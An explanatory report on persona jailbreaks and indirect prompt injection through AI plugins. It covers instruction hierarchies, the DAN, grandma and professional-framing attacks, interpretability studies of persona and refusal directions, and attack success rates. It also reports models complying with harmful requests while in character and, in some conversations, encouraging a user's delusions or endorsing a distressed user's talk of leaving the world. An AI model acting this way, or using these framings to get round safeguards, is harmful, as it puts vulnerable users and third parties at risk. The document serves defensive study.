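# Persona Attacks on AI Assistants and Data Leaks through Their Plugins

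## How chat assistants get their character, instructions and plugins

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a chat program that runs on a large language model, a system that produces text one small piece at a time by predicting what comes next. The companies that sell these assistants train them to refuse certain requests. They also let people link them to mailboxes, calendars and file stores through plugins, which are add-ons that let an assistant read outside data or act on outside services. Some users try to get around the refusals with a persona attack, in which they tell the assistant to play a character with fewer scruples. Outsiders who never talk to the assistant plant text where it will read it, hoping that it will then leak someone's private data through a plugin. When these attacks succeed, it is because of how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant and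 how the finished product receives its instructions.

### One character out of many

Every assistant starts out as a model that can only continue documents. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next words well across a vast collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads. The resulting base model has no particular character, but it can imitate a great many, because predicting human writing well takes some understanding of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story that a base version of Anthropic's Claude continued. Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he has been after the same job for months, and David writes her a lukewarm reference. A sensible continuation has to reflect both what Linda believes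 and what David wants.

A base model can already act as a crude assistant. If a transcript shows a helpful assistant answering questions and stops just before the next answer, the model's most likely continuation is another helpful answer. According to Marks and colleagues, Askell and colleagues used this method in 2021 by putting fourteen sample conversations before the real question.

Companies go further and change the model itself, in a second stage called post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: more training on hand-picked conversations, rewards for answers that score well with a second model trained on people's ratings, and training against a written set of principles. These methods all push the model towards writing what one helpful, honest and harmless assistant would write next. That character is the default persona. OpenAI's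 *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, says that the model can continue any text, but OpenAI designs it to play only one participant in a conversation, "the assistant".

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, take the word "character" rather literally. They argue that post-training mostly selects and refines a persona the model could already imitate, and they point to behaviour that is hard to explain otherwise. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see what training signal would reward mentioning a blazer, but such a claim is easier to explain if the model fills out its assistant with details from the human characters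 it learned first.

Anecdotes like these are weak evidence, since almost any theory can explain a few odd remarks. Marks and colleagues also discuss a training result that is stronger evidence. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the model then began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. When the researchers changed the training requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the effect went away, although the code was the same. This fits the idea that training teaches a model what sort of character would write such a reply. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is malicious, while someone who writes them on request is just following instructions. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, and in particular whether anything besides the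 assistant character drives the model's behavior.

The other characters remain after post-training, which is important for the security of assistants. Lu and colleagues examined the internal activity of three models (Gemma, Qwen and Llama) and concluded that post-training moves a model to one region in a space of possible characters but "only loosely tethers" it there.

### What a refusal is

A refusal is a reply in which the assistant declines all or part of a request because its training taught it to treat such requests as off limits. OpenAI wants its models to do what users and developers ask unless the request falls into certain categories. For those, the model should refuse or give a "safe completion", an answer that stays useful but leaves out the dangerous part. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a hard safety rule overrides a user's request for help making a bomb,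 but the assistant should roast a user who asks for it, despite a lower-ranking rule against abuse.

Users may ask an assistant to play a part, up to a point. OpenAI says that a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the default against swearing. The same request does not lift the rule about bombs. A persona attack uses role-play to try to get around a rule that role-play isn't supposed to change. If Marks and colleagues are even roughly right, the refusal is also part of the character, and the model declines politely because that is what this particular assistant would write at this point in the conversation. Some products add separate filters around the model, but the refusal itself is a learned habit rather than a hard block.

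### Who writes into the context window

The context window is all the text a model can use to produce its next reply, and it has a maximum length. The model retains nothing between replies, so the platform (the product that runs the model, such as ChatGPT) reassembles the window each time. In very long conversations, ChatGPT drops some of the earlier material, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know which parts.

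Several parties write into this window. The company that provides the model can add messages, and so can the developer of the application, such as a travel agency that uses another company's model in its booking service and wants it to discuss only travel. Users typically don't see these messages. The window also contains the user's own messages, the assistant's earlier replies, and whatever the assistant's tools return, such as search results, web pages, emails and plugin responses. Much of what the tools return is untrusted content, meaning text that neither the user nor the developer wrote. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* explains that early systems had one user talking to one AI, while a conversation today may include content from many sources, including the internet. Users also add outside content themselves when they paste in a letter or upload a file.

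OpenAI gives each of these sources a level of authority, and higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* lists the levels in this order.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's published rules and detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through its rules or a message in the conversation | Root |
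| Developer | The maker of the application | Root, system |
| User | The person using it | Root, system, developer |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults on matters such as style | Developers and users, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool output, the assistant's own earlier messages, quoted or untrusted text | Not an instruction at all, unless a higher level makes it one |

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a revision on 29 October 2026 that groups the rules around five values. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compares it with the 2025 version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and calls the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the chain as OpenAI setting the limits, developers directing their applications inside them, and users steering within the bounds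 set by both. Two of the changes Mowshowitz notes matter for plugins. Manipulation by third parties is now one of three named sources of risk, whereas the 2025 version mentioned it only as one way a model might come to pursue the wrong goal. The rule that the model should control the side effects of its actions dropped from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly set it aside. He regrets this change but thinks it may have little practical effect.

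Other companies have similar orders of priority. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compiled one from several vendors' documents, and they warn that it is a summary, not a standard. Vendors disagree, for instance, about how much weight to give the assistant's own earlier messages.

All of these orders describe what companies intend. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Part of the problem is the form in which a model receives its input. The platform converts every message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model processes them as one sequence. The application labels each message with its source, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence. A word processor can display a letter full of instructions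 without carrying them out, because it handles the letter's text separately from its own commands. A language model has no such separation. Any token in the window can in principle influence what the model does next, as Damianakis and Psounis put it, and they cite measurements in which widely used models did not reliably separate instructions from data. Training can make a model give more weight to text with the developer's label, but so far it can't make the model ignore the rest. Some attackers exploit this by formatting their text to look as though it came from a higher level.

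### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" as synonyms. The difference is in what the attacker is up against, and usually in who pays.

A jailbreak is any input meant to make a model produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. The attacker is typically the user, who gets what they wanted if it works, while the harm falls on other people, such as the victims of a bomb built with the model's help. Persona attacks are a type of jailbreak. Damianakis and Psounis mention the "grandma" exploit, in which a user has the model play a doting grandmother who will share the forbidden information. If the user sends this to a model with no application around it, the attack is only a jailbreak, because there are no developer's instructions to override.

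In a prompt injection, the attacker's text overrides the instructions of the application or the user. For example, if someone gets a shop's customer service assistant to recommend a competitor, the attack is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks the shop's rules without defeating the model's safety training. If the same person gets the assistant to explain how to make a bomb, the attack is both, because it defeats the shop's instructions and the safety training.

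Damianakis and Psounis write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the application's standing instructions), u is the user's message and d is the data, such as retrieved documents and tool output. The model should follow s and u and use d only as information. The attacker puts a text x into u or d, and searches for the x most likely to produce a response that serves the attacker's objective. Success is a matter of probability because models choose their words partly at random, so the same text may fail today and succeed tomorrow. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible texts of fifty tokens, so nobody can stop injections by listing every bad text.

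When x is in the user's own message, the injection is direct, and the victim is normally the business that runs the application. When x arrives in a web page, an email, a file or a plugin response, the injection is indirect, and the victim is normally the user, who only asked the assistant to read something. OpenAI uses "prompt injection" only for the indirect kind, which it defines as the work of a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. It classes this with social engineering, the deception of people into acting against their own interest, though the comparison holds only in part. By OpenAI's definition, a customer who talks a shop's assistant into praising a competitor has not carried out a prompt injection. The wider definition, which covers both kinds, seems better because the weakness in the model is the same, but figures that use it may mix attacks on businesses with attacks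 on users.

An attack's method doesn't determine whether it is a jailbreak or an injection. Personas began as a jailbreak technique, but attackers now also use them to override an application's instructions, so Damianakis and Psounis include them in their catalogue of injection techniques.

Planted instructions are still rare on the open web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, about one in 100,000, and a Google measurement showing a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. The low average is not very reassuring for someone whose assistant reads email, because an attacker can email a chosen target instead of waiting for an assistant to visit a web page.

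### Plugins under several names

A planted instruction could do little harm when assistants could only talk. OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) reports 268 plugins in the ChatGPT store on 6 June 2023, most of them visibly made by outside companies. The travel site Kayak, for example, offered one that searched for flights, hotels and rental cars. Each plugin came with a description in ordinary English for the model. Once a user switched a plugin on, the platform put its description into the context window so that the model could work out when to use it. The plugin's maker therefore also writes into the context window, even before the plugin returns any data.

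OpenAI has since turned plugins into actions, which work in much the same way inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that other people set up for a particular purpose. It later added connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email, calendars and cloud storage. Connectors left their test phase in December 2025 and are now called apps, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Developers also connect models to outside tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such links. In the order of authority that Damianakis and Psounis compiled, a tool description ordinarily ranks with the developer's instructions, but a description from an MCP server has no authority. This report calls all of these "plugins", since they all bring outside text to a model or carry out its requests.

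Ines, an invented user, runs the office of a small theatre. She has linked her assistant to her mailbox and calendar, and it can also open web pages. Her mailbox holds contracts, salary figures and a letter from her doctor. Each morning she asks the assistant to go through the new mail, check any dates against her calendar and deal with whatever is simple. OpenAI advises against a similar instruction, "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because giving the model that much freedom makes it easier for hidden text to mislead it.

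When the assistant answers Ines, its context window holds the platform's rules, the descriptions of her plugins, her request and the morning's emails. Anyone who knows her address could have written one of those emails. A stranger can also send her a calendar invitation with text in its description, or a link to a page that the assistant opens to check a date. Under the intended order of authority, none of these writers can give the assistant instructions, but their text comes after her request in the same sequence of tokens.

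Ines's assistant can also send messages, create events that other people will see and request web addresses. Each is an outbound channel, an action by which data can leave her control. Damianakis and Psounis report that practitioners work on the assumption that a model's own behaviour cannot make an assistant safe once it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Ines's assistant has had all three since she linked her mailbox.

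## What changes inside a model when it is told to play a harmful character

A persona attack doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. It only adds text to the context window. The change from refusing to answering must therefore happen in the calculations the model runs while it reads that text and writes a reply. Researchers can inspect these calculations in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Outsiders can't inspect them in ChatGPT or Claude, so nearly all the evidence comes from models smaller than the leading ones.

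### Four kinds of persona instruction

In 2022 and 2023, many users told ChatGPT to become "Do Anything Now", or DAN, an AI that supposedly had none of ChatGPT's restrictions. DAN is hardly a character. It has no past or motive, and it answers questions as the assistant does, only without the rules. Researchers still use DAN as a test, and Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tried it on several open-weight models in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*.

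Other attackers ask for a human villain, such as a Machiavellian schemer or, in the prompts that Lu and colleagues tested, an eco-extremist who promotes violence. Giving the harmful answer is in character because the villain has a motive for it. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) compared how faithfully leading models play characters across a moral range. The models played kind characters well and villains worse, and they struggled most when the part called for deceit, manipulation or selfishness. The paper attributes this to a conflict with safety training. The result is only mildly reassuring, because the benchmark scored acting, and a model that plays a poisoner unconvincingly can still give accurate information about poisons.

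Assigning the model a respectable profession avoids the conflict. *Foot In The Door* (2024) sorts jailbreaks by the psychology behind them and separates roles without moral constraints from lawful ones that deal with crime, such as police officer or detective. All four test prompts in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) give the model a lawful job of this kind, in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security team's practice attack or a historical case study. An attacker can also claim such a job for himself, which is a different trick.

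In the last kind, the model gets no instruction to change character but may gradually stop sounding like the assistant over a long conversation, either because the user escalates in small steps or because of the subject being discussed. Lu and colleagues found both patterns in their case studies, as well as shifts caused by a single deliberate prompt.

### Why playing a part competes with refusing

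*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early explanation that researchers still use. Companies train a model towards several objectives that can conflict. The model learns to follow instructions, and is penalised for refusing harmless ones, but it also learns to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which following a harmless-looking instruction leads to the harmful answer.

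In one attack, the attacker tells the model to begin its reply with an eager phrase of agreement. The model complies because starting a reply that way is harmless. A refusal is then unlikely, since people seldom agree enthusiastically and then decline. Role-play follows the same pattern. Users legitimately ask for stories, games and practice interviews, companies want their models to be good at them, and some developers train models specifically to adopt roles. Once the model has accepted a part, refusing means breaking character and failing at the task it has taken on.

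Wei and colleagues named a second weakness, mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers far fewer situations than pre-training does, so a model may know how to play thousands of characters but have learned to refuse mostly as one of them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates both ideas and tests the second by combining attack techniques that a model can resist individually.

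One weakness of this account is that it fits almost any successful jailbreak after the fact. It also doesn't explain what happens in the model when the objectives conflict, and there are at least two possibilities. The assistant may still be answering, with its reluctance outweighed by the instruction to play along. Or, if Marks and colleagues are right that the refusal belongs to the assistant character, a different character that was never inclined to refuse may be answering. Telling these apart requires looking at the model's internal state.

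### Mapping the characters

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, carrying a list of numbers called activations from one layer to the next. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer reads the list and adds its own numbers to those in it, and the running total is called the residual stream. One can think of the list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If the points for angry replies lie consistently to one side of the points for calm replies, the line from calm to angry is a direction for anger. Researchers can measure how far any reply lies along this direction, and they can add some of it to the activations to see whether the model becomes angrier.

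Lu and colleagues applied this to whole characters. With help from a Claude model, they drew up 275 roles, such as *gamer*, *consultant*, *oracle* and *hive*, and five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that characters would answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. The model answered every question under each of the five prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role. For comparison, they collected 1,200 responses to the same questions from the model as its ordinary self.

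A second model then judged whether each response fully played the role, played it somewhat while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. Lu and colleagues discarded the responses in the last group. For each remaining role, they averaged the activations in a middle layer over all the response tokens to get a long list of numbers. They averaged full and partial performances separately, so a role could yield two lists, and each model ended up with between 377 and 463 lists.

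Principal component analysis identified the main ways in which these characters differ. The method finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most, then the direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components, out of thousands of possible dimensions, accounted for 70% of the variation among characters. The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lay at one end of it, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The ordinary assistant lay almost at the edge of the consultants' end on this component and somewhere in the middle on the others.

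The assistant's position suggested a simpler measure. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as

v = (mean activations of the default assistant) − (mean activations of the fully role-played characters)

so that a high value along v means that the model is behaving like its default persona. This axis nearly coincides with the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.) They recommend the subtraction over the principal component for other models, since nothing guarantees that the largest difference among characters will always be how assistant-like they are.

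Part of the axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. With the direction added, base models completed sentences about themselves by describing helpful people, such as therapists and consultants, and talked less about spiritual purposes. This supports Marks and colleagues' account of post-training. But all the character components together account for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Most of the rest probably reflects what the model is saying, regardless of which character is saying it.

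### Distance from the assistant and harmful answers

Pushing a model away from the assistant end of the axis changes the identity it gives. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist and then asked where it came from, it normally answered that it was a language model from Alibaba. After the push, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Pushing harder made the models' responses mystical and theatrical.

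To test persona attacks, Lu and colleagues used 1,100 pairs of a harmful character and a harmful question from a 2023 collection covering 44 types of harm. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which another model judged the answer harmful. The rate was between 0.5% and 4.5% without a persona and between 65.3% and 88.5% with one. The judge agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 answers, so scoring errors can't explain a gap this large.

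Adding the assistant direction during these attacks substantially reduced harmful answers. The models stayed in the conversation and gave harmless advice rather than refusing much more often. For example, a model playing the eco-extremist recommended boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage. Steering in the opposite direction slightly raised the attacks' success rate.

In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues separated the persona from the harmful request. They gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then asked one of 440 harmful questions in the second. Across 2,750 openings, they measured how far the first answer lay from the assistant. This distance correlated with harmful answers in the second turn, with r between 0.39 and 0.52, so it accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variance in harmfulness between openings.

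An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model that leaves its default persona can take on harmful traits but doesn't always do so. Staying near the assistant predicts harmless answers more reliably than leaving it predicts harmful ones, since openings that stayed at the assistant end very rarely led to harm. The axis can therefore be used to detect unusual behaviour, but it would be a poor way to identify harmful characters.

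### Drift without an attacker

The same measurement shows that models can leave the default persona without being asked to. Lu and colleagues had three strong models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with each of their three target models. The targets stayed near the assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted far from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about whether an AI has an inner life. This happened with every target and every simulated user.

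Some of the results were dangerous. In one conversation, a user was developing a theory about AI consciousness, and their family was worried. Qwen told the user they were "touching the edges of something real". In another, an emotionally distressed user mentioned leaving the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea instead of recognising an emergency. No attacker was involved, and neither user was asking for forbidden information.

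A model's position on the axis depends mainly on the latest message, so the data only partly fit the idea of "drift", in which a model slides further with each turn under its own momentum. Lu and colleagues used 15,000 user messages to test how well a message's content predicted where the next reply would lie on the axis. Content explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A long conversation goes astray largely because the user's messages change, partly in response to what the model has written.

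Drift can also undo a persona attack, since an imposed character can wear off like the default one. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be a broker of inside information, it began far from the assistant persona and consistently answered unethical questions. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back, and by the end it refused a question about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated trials. In an older experiment, described in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues had a Llama model talk to itself and saw significant drift within eight rounds. According to Lu and colleagues, a system prompt had assigned the personality that faded.

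*ContextEcho* (2026) complicates the finding that coding causes little drift. Its benchmark covers 23 models, and it found drift in models from ten organisations during long programming sessions with many tool-using steps. This evidence extends beyond the open-weight models in the Assistant Axis work. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one barely drifted. Compaction, in which a summary replaces the older part of a session, didn't reliably reset them. Lu's conversations may have been too short to show this drift. However, the drift in *ContextEcho* was mainly in how the models described themselves and in their tone, which is well short of giving dangerous instructions.

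### Holding the model near its default

If leaving the assistant's region makes harmful answers possible, one remedy is to stop the model from leaving. Lu and colleagues call theirs activation capping. While the model runs, they replace its activations h at certain layers according to

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and the projection ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activations h lie along that axis. The threshold τ is the lowest projection allowed.

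Suppose τ is 5 and the model, partway into a villain's monologue, has a projection of 2. Then ⟨h, v⟩ − τ is −3, the minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, and subtracting −3 times v adds three units of the assistant direction, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection had been 7, the difference would have been 2, the minimum of 2 and 0 would have been 0, and nothing would have changed. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum projection. It changes only the component along the axis and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone, which hopefully includes most of the content.

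Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections from role-played and ordinary responses, which is about the average for ordinary responses. Capping a single layer wasn't enough. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, both well into the second half. With these settings, harmful responses to the persona attacks fell by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't fall, and some rose slightly. In the replayed conversations, the capped Qwen stopped encouraging the user's delusions, and the capped Llama treated the distressed user's messages as signs of a crisis.

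This is a good result for such a simple change, but it has limits. A 60% cut from success rates like those above would still leave about a quarter to a third of the attacks working. All the attacks came from a single collection, and their writers in 2023 couldn't have designed them to beat capping, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who adapt. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings from a sweep that they scored on the same attacks and tests, which may inflate the final figure. They applied the cap only to Qwen and Llama models, which are not frontier models and were not using step-by-step reasoning. Only someone who runs the model can edit its activations, so a company that builds its product on another company's model usually can't use the method.

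### Does the model still recognise the harm?

The Assistant Axis shows that a model has moved away from its usual assistant persona when a persona attack succeeds, but not whether it still represents the request as harmful while in character. If it does and answers anyway, defenders can still use that representation as a warning signal.

An earlier result made the second case plausible. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined activations at the end of the user's request and at the short run of markers after it, which signal the start of the assistant's turn. Activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model was going to refuse at the markers. Deleting the markers cut refusals of harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and by smaller amounts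 in two others. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction and along the refusal direction had opposite effects in a task designed to separate them, which is better evidence that the two are encoded separately than the grouping alone.

Chowdhury and colleagues studied role-play using harmful requests from two standard test sets. For each request, they wrote a harmless version with the same topic, grammar and output format. They gave both versions to four open-weight models, with and without a role-play framing. The models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests without the framing, and between 0% and 10.4% with it.

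The internal measure compares two differences. Let r be the average difference in activations between harmful requests and their harmless twins when there is no role-play, and δ the same difference under role-play. The score is

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A score near 1 means that role-play has left the distinction between harmful and harmless intact, and a score near 0 means that the distinction has nearly vanished along the original direction. In the later layers of the models, for requests that the model refused without role-play but answered with it, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request and 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. For requests that the model still refused under role-play, the score at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30, which is lower than without role-play but two or three times as high as for the requests it answered. Chowdhury and colleagues use the term "safety-relay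 attenuation" for this pattern, in which the distinction survives where the model reads the request but fades by the time it begins to reply.

To test whether the fading causes the harmful answers or merely accompanies them, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing difference back at the start of the answer. In the best settings, the models again refused every affected request. Because the settings were chosen and tested on the same requests, the 100% shows that the place matters but not how well a repair would work on new requests. A related set of edits, which pushed the models towards their state without the role-play scenario, also raised refusals of the harmless twins, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. An increase as large as Gemma's would make the edits of little use as a defence. Chowdhury and colleagues also acknowledge a flaw in the main comparison, which is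 that for most of the models the role-play prompts lacked a standard opening message that the plain prompts had. Gemma had the message in neither condition and showed the same pattern.

Overall, the evidence suggests that a model playing a harmful character recognises the harm but fails to refuse. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a study by Qin and colleagues in which models gave harmful answers in character even after acknowledging the risk in their written reasoning. A result from Bosco and Srinivasan fits this account less well. They trained a simple detector to flag harmful requests from a model's activations. On RWKV-6, a model with an unusual architecture, it flagged every harmful request in plain form and none of them once they were wrapped in the DAN persona. The information may still have been there in a form the detector had not learned to read, but that would not help someone relying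 on the detector.

Chowdhury and colleagues split each role-play prompt into the character description, the surrounding scenario, and the closing task rules and output instructions, then tested every combination. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points on average. Adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points, while adding the character to both raised it by only 12.4. The character's small contribution may partly be a ceiling effect, since the prompt already worked well without it. But the results suggest that in these professional framings, much of the effect people attribute to the persona comes from the fictional setting and the demand for a particular kind of output.

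Other evidence suggests that the character matters more. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model to have an "evil" character and measured how strongly its activations pointed in the corresponding direction. They pointed strongly in that direction during persona attacks that matched the character, but stayed near their normal level during plain malicious requests. The paper compared successful attacks with failed plain requests, so the difference may partly reflect success rather than persona. Also, most attackers face a model that has not been trained to be evil.

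### Persona and refusal as separate directions

Two papers from 2026 measured the direction that moves a model away from the assistant character and the direction that suppresses refusal, and found that they do not line up. This implies that refusal is not simply a property of the assistant character.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a direction for a "compliant" persona in two small models. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B along it cut its refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. The compliant direction was nearly at right angles to both the refusal direction (cosine −0.18) and the Assistant Axis (cosine +0.10). So a push can remove almost all refusals while barely moving the model along the Assistant Axis, which capping constrains. If this holds for persona attacks made with ordinary text, capping could miss some of them.

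Counting only refusals would have suggested a nearly complete collapse of safety under the compliant push, which overstates the danger. Only 42.2% of the answers were harmful according to either of two automatic judges. Another 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, and were typically incoherent or off topic.

Zhong and Li argue that the persona acts late, at the point where the model turns a decision to refuse into words. Their most striking evidence is that removing the compliant direction at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction at layer 22 left them at 1.6%. But they had added the compliant direction at layer 20, so removing it there more or less undid the change. Removing it at layer 18 had no effect, as one would expect, because it had not yet been added. The result at layer 22 is more informative, because removing the direction two layers after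 it was added still restored refusals to 85.9%. Removing it at layer 24 restored them only to 49.8%. These results support the claim that the persona direction reduces refusals and that later layers quickly build on it, but they don't show that layers 20 to 22 are special.

Zhong and Li obtained their "persona" direction by comparing instructions to answer fully with instructions to be evasive, some of which told the model outright to refuse. This "persona" is closer to an attitude than to a character, and a direction built this way was almost certain to affect refusals.

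Bosco and Srinivasan used actual role-play attacks and compared the direction that a role-play prompt adds to a harmful request with the refusal direction. One of their models was Falcon-Mamba-7B, which doesn't use attention, the mechanism by which transformers such as Llama and Qwen pass information between tokens. In the transformers, they compared the directions in both the residual stream and the attention output before the model adds it to that stream.

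| Measured by | Model | Where | Cosine between persona and refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Li | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream | −0.18 |
| Zhong and Li | Qwen2.5-7B | Residual stream | −0.28 |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream | +0.52 to +0.65 |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Llama-3.1-8B | Attention output | +0.08 to +0.17 |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Mistral-7B | Residual stream | +0.74 to +0.76 |
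| Bosco and Srinivasan | Mistral-7B | Attention output | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Falcon-Mamba-7B | Layer output | −0.30 |

None of these values is close to −1, so adopting a persona is not simply the reverse of refusal in any of them. The papers also report opposite signs for the same model, probably because one treats a persona as an attitude and the other as a whole role-play prompt. The positive values mean that the role-play prompt moved the model's activations towards the refusal side, yet Mistral still answered. Bosco and Srinivasan computed the refusal direction as the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so the role-play prompt may have made the request look more harmful. That would fit the findings on harm recognition, but nobody has tested it directly.

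Bosco and Srinivasan then strengthened refusal and suppressed the persona, separately and together, and measured attack success. They used a DAN-style role-play on Falcon-Mamba and a Machiavellian persona on Mistral.

| Change to the model | Falcon-Mamba-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Strengthen refusal only | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Suppress persona only | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

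Suppressing the persona alone had almost no effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model would refuse if it weren't playing the character. Strengthening refusal helped more, but the model still tended to fail by opening with a disclaimer and then complying. In a related test on Falcon-Mamba, 169 of 200 answers opened with a disclaimer, and 28 of those explicitly went on to give the harmful instructions. Bosco and Srinivasan think the role-play in the context pulls the model back into character as it writes. Combining the two interventions works because it keeps the model from complying at the start and from relapsing later.

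How separate the persona and refusal directions are depends on where in the model they are measured. In Mistral's residual stream, where they are closely aligned, the same combined change left the attack's success rate at 100% because removing the persona also removed the added refusal. The fix also generalized poorly. It failed on two models with other architectures, and on Mistral it reduced the success rate of a DAN-style role-play only from 86.0% to 51.0%.

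The Machiavellian persona succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B only 1.0% of the time, so the model needed no fix. But Chowdhury and colleagues also tested Llama, along with three other models, and none refused more than about a tenth of the harmful requests when the prompt presented them as threat analysis, intelligence work or history. The two experiments measured different things, so their results can't be compared exactly, but here the professional framings worked far better than the villain persona.

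## How often persona attacks succeed and what lowers the rate

Some of the gap between the professional framings and the Machiavellian persona on Llama-3.1-8B may come from how the two research teams counted successes.

### How researchers produce a success rate

An attack success rate depends on which harmful requests researchers test, how many times they try each one, and how a human or model judge decides which answers count as harmful. A different choice for any of these can change the rate substantially, even for the same model. For example, one attempt may be a single message or a search in which a program sends dozens of messages.

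The judge that takes the least compute is a program that looks for stock phrases of refusal and counts every other answer as a success. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared such a program with the majority verdict of three people on 100 answers. The program counted 53.2% of the unsuccessful attempts as successes, presumably because a model can give a useless reply without using a refusal phrase. GPT-4 made the same mistake with 4.8% of them. Each judge missed 13.2% of the real successes.

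### Persona attacks in 2023

*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi et al., 2023) measured persona attacks on three models then among the strongest. The researchers listed 43 categories of content that the companies' rules forbade and had GPT-4 write one question for each. GPT-4 also invented characters who would willingly answer and wrote the instructions for playing them. With five characters per question, three versions of each instruction and three answers to each version, each model gave 45 answers per category, or 1,935 in total. For comparison, each model answered every question 20 times without a character.

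The share of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.48% in GPT-4, from 0.23% to 35.92% in the open-weight model Vicuna-33B, and from 1.40% to 61.03% in Claude 2. One sentence in the paper swaps Vicuna and Claude 2, but the abstract and tables agree on these figures. The starting rates correspond to two harmful answers out of 860 for GPT-4, two for Vicuna, and twelve for Claude 2.

GPT-4 also judged the answers. When Shah and colleagues labelled 300 of them by hand, they found that GPT-4 had caught only 66% of the harmful ones, and that 91% of those it flagged were harmful. The published rates are therefore lower bounds. If the same proportions held for the persona answers alone, GPT-4's true rate of harmful answers would be about 59%, not 42%.

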